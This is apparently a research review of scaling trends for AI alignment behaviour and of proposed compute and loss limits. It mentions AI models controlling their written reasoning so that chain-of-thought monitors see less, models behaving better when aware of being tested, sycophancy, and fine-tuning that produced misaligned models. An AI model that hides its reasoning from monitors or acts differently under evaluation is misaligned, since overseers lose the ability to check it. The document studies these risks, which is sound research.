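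| Model | Tokens | Loss | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30 billion | 2.481 | 49.4% |
| 1 billion parameters | 300 billion | 2.306 | 46.6% |
| 12 billion parameters | 30 billion | 2.274 | 45.8% |
| 12 billion parameters | 300 billion | 2.100 | 40.0% |

Training lowers both models' loss by 0.175. Accuracy falls by 2.9 points in the small model and by 5.8 in the large one, although all four data points lie on one curve. A regression on log parameters, log tokens and their product would give a negative interaction.

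The relative size of the two main effects is more informative. At the centre of the grid that Michaelov and Bergen used, about a billion parameters and 42 billion tokens, the loss formula implies that a tenfold increase in tokens should have about 0.8 times the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. The estimated ratio is 1.1 for TruthfulQA-MC2 and 3.3 for Pattern Match Suppression. A ratio of 3.3 is much harder to reconcile with a loss curve than 1.1, which could still be compatible with one. Checkpoints with an unfinished learning-rate schedule have a higher loss than the formula gives, so further training probably lowers loss by more than the formula implies.

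A researcher could avoid the formula by fitting a flexible curve of accuracy against each checkpoint's measured loss, then adding model size to the regression. If size still predicts accuracy at equal loss, one curve does not fit all the data. If size does not predict accuracy at equal loss, the interaction came only from the curve's nonlinearity.

### What it means when the data don't pool

A failure to pool can have three causes, which call for different responses.

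The families may fall on separate curves because the axis measures capability poorly. In that case, they fall on one curve when plotted against a better measure, as they did for task performance when Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a capability score. The better axis should also predict families left out of the fit, because trying many axes and keeping the one with the neatest curve will sometimes put the families on one curve by luck, particularly when there are only three or four.

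The training recipe may have a separate effect. In that case, the gap between families remains on every reasonable axis, and it changes when a developer changes the recipe while capability stays about the same. Cai and colleagues found this pattern in Yi-1.5, whose chat versions were clearly better than the base versions at following instructions but differed minimally in other skills. Tice and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their models differed only in the added documents. An axis that removed such a gap would hide the effect of training, which is what a developer most needs to know.

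It is also possible that no capability measure determines the behaviour, even within one recipe. In Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated fine-tuning runs, only two open-weight models became misaligned both times. When repeated runs of the same model differ this much, neither a new axis nor a family offset will put the points on a curve. Measuring each model again with new test questions shows how much of the scatter is noise in the metric. If most of the scatter is not noise, the plot should show the range of outcomes at each level of capability, and a developer would have to test each new model instead of predicting its behaviour from a trend line.

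## Thresholds and forecasts: how each axis performs outside the fitted data

A curve that fits existing models can still fail on the next one, which usually lies beyond the range of the data. Researchers have tested such extrapolations mostly on capabilities, by trying to predict when an ability will appear or checking whether a fit to older models holds for newer ones. Laws and company proposals that set limits on compute or loss depend on the same kind of extrapolation.

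### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in small models but present in large ones, so extrapolating from small models could not have predicted them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jump in ability comes from the metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. They expected smooth improvement under a continuous metric, such as the probability of the correct answer.

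Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, accept part of this but object that in many practical settings the outcome that matters is itself all-or-nothing, such as whether a piece of malicious software works. They also still saw a threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they scored models by probability. Du and colleagues' threshold near a loss of 2.2 also remained under a continuous metric. So the choice of metric explains some but not all sudden rises.

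Later work by Schaeffer found that, on multiple-choice tests, the log-probability of the right answer correlates strongly with pretraining compute. The correlation drops when researchers convert log-probabilities to probabilities and compare them with those of the wrong options, and it drops again when they convert the result to accuracy. The wrong options cause this decline, so forecasting accuracy also requires forecasting their probabilities.

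The same thing can happen with sycophancy. Suppose the probability that a model agrees with a mistaken user on one prompt is 30%, 45% and 60% in three successive models. If the test records only the more likely of two replies, the measured agreement rate is 0%, 0% and 100%. Averaging over many prompts smooths the curve only if the probability of agreement passes 50% at different points for different prompts.

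The choice of axis can also make a rise look sudden, especially when the axis is release date. At the rates METR fitted to OpenAI's models, loss took five and a half months to fall by 0.01 before February 2026 and a little over three weeks afterwards. A behaviour that changes smoothly over that range of loss would look gradual in the first period and sudden in the second.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

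Snell and colleagues wanted to predict where an ability would appear using only models that don't have it yet. They put loss on the horizontal axis because earlier studies had found that it predicts test scores well. Their model of the score is flat until the loss falls to a certain point, then rises in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B the score before the ability appears, A the slope and E the loss at which the ability appears. While every model scores at chance, we can infer from the scores only that E is lower than the losses reached so far.

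Fine-tuning gets around this. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a task, the models rose above chance at a higher loss, and more examples moved the point further. They described the shift by

E(D) = C + k × (log D)^α

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and C, k and α are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

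Suppose, as an invented example, that an ability appears at a loss of E = 2.0 + 0.05 ln D, where D is the number of examples the model is given. The ability then appears at a loss of 2.43 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at 2.31 after fine-tuning on 500, and at 2.08 with five examples in the prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.25 would not see the ability when prompting the model, but would see it after fine-tuning on 500 examples and could predict that it will appear without fine-tuning at a loss near 2.08.

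The real experiments used checkpoints from the open model family OpenLLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases, the prediction worked for models trained with four times as much compute as those used in the fit.

Near a loss of 2.1, the refitted formula from Besiroglu and colleagues implies that four times more compute lowers loss by only about 0.06, and that an error of 0.1 corresponds to about seven times more compute. This conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA's losses come from different text than the losses used to fit the formula. Still, an error that looks small on a loss axis can be too large for us to predict which of a developer's next few models will cross the threshold.

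At equal loss, the three OpenLLaMA sizes also scored similarly after fine-tuning. This supports the loss axis, which did badly in the studies of overtraining and learning rates. But these models were all trained on the same corpus and fine-tuned on the task that Snell and colleagues tested, so the result doesn't cover general assistant training.

For alignment, the method is better at forecasting abilities than dispositions. Fine-tuning a model to plan a deception could show that a slightly stronger model will be able to do it without fine-tuning. But a model fine-tuned to flatter users mostly just learns to flatter them, which gives little evidence of whether the next model will do so by default.

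### Checking a compute forecast on later models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Many of these are post-trained versions of the same base model, so they have the same pretraining compute but very different scores.

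Because of that spread, they fitted the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute instead of the average. The curve has the form

boundary = y₀ + h ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ the floor, h the height of the rise, and b is never negative. To find a high percentile, the fitting procedure penalises errors unequally. Setting the curve one point too low for a model costs 49 times as much as setting it one point too high, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models exceed it.

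To test the boundary over time, they divided models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores, into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three were the quarters that followed, up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period and checked it on the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the boundary hold for later models? |
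|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Partly |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems | 54% | No, later models exceeded it too often |

"Yes" means that the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is less strict than it sounds, because if 96% of models fall below the curve, twice as many exceed it as intended (4% rather than 2%). Compute helped only moderately. The curve missed the intended share on later models by an average of 2.2 points across all six tests, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

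Zhang and colleagues checked each boundary only at levels of compute that both periods covered. The test therefore shows whether a curve still holds as methods change, not whether it extends to larger training runs.

The boundary moved on the tests that depend most on post-training. Base models scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Alignment metrics probably resemble IFEval more than MMLU-Pro, since developers train assistants to refuse, admit mistakes and follow instructions. A curve of sycophancy against pretraining compute could therefore become outdated within months.

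The percentile approach would suit alignment because it could show both the typical and the worst behaviour found at each level of compute, but it needs far more data than most alignment studies have. In a survey of 50 models, only one should exceed a 98th-percentile curve, so a single unusual model could determine the curve's shape.

### When the trend turns around

Extrapolating a smooth fit can also get the direction of a trend wrong. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) tested eleven tasks from the inverse scaling contest on larger models, up to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of the largest models in the contest. Only four of the tasks still got worse with scale. On six, performance fell and then rose again, and on the last it improved with scale.

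Extending the contest's downward trends over a fivefold increase in compute would therefore have given the wrong direction for seven of the eleven tasks. That increase is only 0.7 of an order of magnitude, which a single new generation of models can easily cover. The likely reason is the same as for the negated questions about beagles, where mid-sized models answer as if the "not" were absent and larger ones may take it into account.

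Plotting against loss or benchmark score could make these reversals easier to predict if they occurred at the same value in every model family. The comparison of Pythia with Anthropic's models ruled out a common threshold in parameters, tokens or compute for one such reversal, but nobody has run the same comparison on loss.

### Why small models can understate the work ahead

Even when a trend never turns, its slope can change. Canale proves this for the effort needed to keep a model at a fixed safety target. Suppose the total effort is a sum of power laws, one for each risk:

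B(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

Let w_r be risk r's share of the total. The slope of the curve on a log-log plot is then the weighted average of the exponents, α_eff = Σ w_r α_r. As N grows, a risk with an above-average exponent takes up a larger share, at the rate

dw_r ÷ d ln N = w_r (α_r − α_eff)

Multiplying by α_r and adding up over the risks gives

dα_eff ÷ d ln N = Σ w_r (α_r − α_eff)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the exponents, which can't be negative. Unless all the exponents are equal, the slope therefore rises with size, and a straight line fitted to small models falls below the true curve at large sizes.

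Take two risks, with N in billions of parameters and B = 9N^0.5 + N^1.2:

| Parameters | Effort | Slope at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.57 |
| 10 billion | 44 | 0.75 |
| 100 billion | 341 | 1.02 |
| 1 trillion | 4,266 | 1.15 |

A line through the first two sizes has a slope of 0.65 and predicts an effort of 870 at a trillion parameters, about a fifth of the true figure. It also wrongly implies that effort will keep growing more slowly than a budget proportional to N. The true slope passes 1 near 100 billion parameters, and beyond that size effort grows faster than the budget.

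If compute is a power of N, each term is still a power law on a compute axis, so the direction of the error stays the same. The curve bends more on a loss axis because loss approaches a floor. Each further drop of 0.01 requires multiplying N by a larger factor, so even a single power law bends upwards when the logarithm of effort is plotted against loss.

The proof requires every term to be positive and every exponent to be fixed. It doesn't apply if developers switch to a better method at some size, or if correcting one risk makes another easier to correct, which adds a negative term. It also doesn't apply to a misbehaviour rate, which can't grow as a power law for long because it can't exceed 100%. The proof describes the true curve, so noise can still make a particular fit too steep.

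Canale measured four behaviours in Qwen2.5. For two of them, false answers and risky dispositions, the slopes between neighbouring model sizes rose towards 1 among the larger models.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

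The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models and trigger safety obligations. SB 53 counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a model's legal total can be well to the right of its 6ND estimate on a compute axis.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that frontier-AI laws largely assume that bigger pretraining runs are the route to more advanced capabilities. Reasoning models weaken that assumption, as does Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

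Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, 机器之心 reports. How long the lower threshold would help depends on how quickly methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. If it falls 16-fold a year, the cut offsets ten months.

A legal compute threshold can usefully select models for closer examination even if it doesn't predict their behaviour, and a developer can tell before training starts whether a run will cross it. But a fixed threshold becomes worse at selecting models as methods improve. An alignment trend plotted against compute has the same weakness, which is easier to overlook because developers don't complain about outdated research plots.

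### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposes a limit on loss instead. Developers would agree on a level, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of such a milestone, quoted by Davidmanheim, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Once developers reached that milestone, they would set the next limit.

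According to 机器之心, Pachocki favours loss because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also use it as a warning of abilities that nobody is testing for, and can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which shows up in loss but not in a count of operations.

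GPT-6.2 has a log-perplexity of 0.761 and OpenAI's unreleased November model has 0.732. Both are not far above the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities. He extrapolates from recent progress and doesn't say which capabilities he expects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. Even if we could forecast loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know what a model at 0.69 can do, and we would know even less about how it behaves.

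#### Could developers game a loss limit?

Kaplan's reply lists several ways to raise a model's loss without weakening the finished assistant. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, replace next-token prediction with another objective, or let its data drift from the format of the test text. None of these need involve cheating, and the incentive is strong because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a composite like the ECI, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors could more easily catch the lie.

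Yano and colleagues have in effect already tested the first of these. Pretraining at a constant learning rate raised their models' losses by up to 0.13, several times the width of Pachocki's window, without making the fine-tuned models worse. They measured loss on different text, so the comparison with the window is rough.

Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures, except by a developer that deliberately sabotages its results on the test text. That seems right when loss is compared with ordinary benchmarks, where practice can raise scores. An evaluator could close the learning-rate loophole by lowering the rate on a copy of the model before measuring its loss. A developer that trains for a different objective would be harder to counter.

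#### Would a limit push developers towards reinforcement learning?

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to train smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning, perhaps with next-token prediction slipped into that stage. He considers this more dangerous. 凤凰网科技 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. More training on a task that rewards the wrong behaviour strengthens that behaviour.

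Kaplan supports this with, in effect, a small alignment scaling plot. Anthropic used automated audits to score misaligned behaviour in four Claude models from the same generation of post-training, where lower is better. The scores fell as the base model became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Four scores in random order would fall at every step one time in 24. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have lowered its score. The comparison also doesn't directly test his argument, because it shows better behaviour with stronger base models, whereas a loss limit would hold the base model fixed and increase reinforcement learning. Testing this effect would take a grid of base models and training steps like the one Perez and colleagues used.

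The opposite risk is that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has found this and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He replies that pretraining also improves the monitoring models. This answers the concern only if they improve at least as fast as the models they monitor, and neither company has published a curve comparing the two.

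#### What carries on under a limit

Capabilities would keep rising even if loss stopped falling. Ivanov estimates that progress would slow by half at most. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, and 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, or 52% as much (interval 35% to 75%). At those rates, a 20-point gain would take a year and a half if loss kept falling and almost three years if it didn't.

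The estimate comes from a period without a cap, and Ivanov isn't sure it would hold under one. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into post-training, which could make progress faster than he calculates. But post-training might run into diminishing returns without better base models.

Research on pretraining methods would continue too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists, among the problems Anthropic raises, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a rival who stole the accumulated methods could end the pause at once. A loss limit, unlike a compute limit, prevents better methods from producing a stronger base model while it is in force, so loss could drop a long way as soon as developers lift it. They would then have to use an alignment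 trend measured over small drops in loss to predict behaviour after a large one.

#### Alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also measure the finished model and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's, to test models before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested that a company wait some days before using a new model for its own AI research.

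Capability scores are also hard to compare. In the figures Kaplan published, Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. A shared limit would need one rule for how much reasoning effort and tooling each model gets.

Stein-Perlman prefers to limit total compute or, failing that, to require a delay before deployment, because restricting individual models leaves research unrestricted. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules. None of these proposals requires an accurate curve of behaviour against capability, which is an advantage because the existing curves are poor.

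### Turning a forecast into a date

A forecast that a behaviour will become common "soon" combines two others: the point on the capability axis where it happens, and the date when models reach that point. In symbols,

waiting time = (threshold − current position) ÷ yearly progress

Suppose the latest model has an ECI of 160 and is sycophantic 20% of the time, and that sycophancy rises by one percentage point per ECI point. Sycophancy will reach 50% at an ECI of 190. At a growth rate of 16.6 ECI points a year, that will take 22 months. If the slope could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.25, sycophancy will reach 50% at an ECI between 184 and 197.5, which will take 17 to 27 months.

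This range leaves out uncertainty about the yearly rate of progress. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI trends have each roughly doubled in speed once, as nostalgebraist found, so a forecast from either company's earlier trend would have put later thresholds about twice as far away as they were. If the current rate could halve or double, the wait in the example is anywhere from 9 months to four and a half years. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rate of progress along the axis, so more measurements of sycophancy would hardly reduce it.

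The cause of the latest change also matters. If Anthropic's speed-up came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist suspects, the new rate could continue. If it came from AI systems helping with research, the rate could keep rising, and a straight-line forecast would give dates that are too late.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six one-step and two-step methods of forecasting AI agents' performance by fitting them to older models and checking them on newer ones. One-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Two-step methods first predict a general capability measure, such as a principal component of many benchmarks, and then predict the score from that. A one-step forecast from release date assumes that capability will keep growing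 at its past rate. A two-step forecast keeps that assumption in a separate step, so a researcher can revise it without refitting the behaviour curve.

A third step, from loss to capability, adds more error. Anthropic's capability score rose 4.7 points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while loss fell by 0.002. It rose 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while loss fell by 0.011. A forecaster who used the ratio from the first upgrade to convert loss into capability would have expected the second to raise the score by about 26 points.

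Pachocki's window shows how much a forecast date can vary even when the threshold is fixed. The table starts from OpenAI's November model, at 0.732. The slowest rate in the table is METR's estimate for the years before February 2026. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up since then at about 4 to 10 times, with a central estimate of 7.1.

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
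|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (the earlier rate) | 17 months | 28 months |
| 0.088 (4 times faster) | 4 months | 7 months |
| 0.156 (7.1 times faster) | 2½ months | 4 months |
| 0.22 (10 times faster) | under 2 months | 3 months |

At the central rate, OpenAI would have a model in the window by about February 2027. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, even the fastest of these rates would be too slow.

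Starting from GPT-6.2, the latest released model in the series, adds about two months at the central rate. Anthropic also has a stronger model in internal use, with a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A dated alignment forecast therefore has to specify whether its date refers to the end of training, first internal use or public release, since people inside the company may encounter the behaviour months before anyone outside can measure it.
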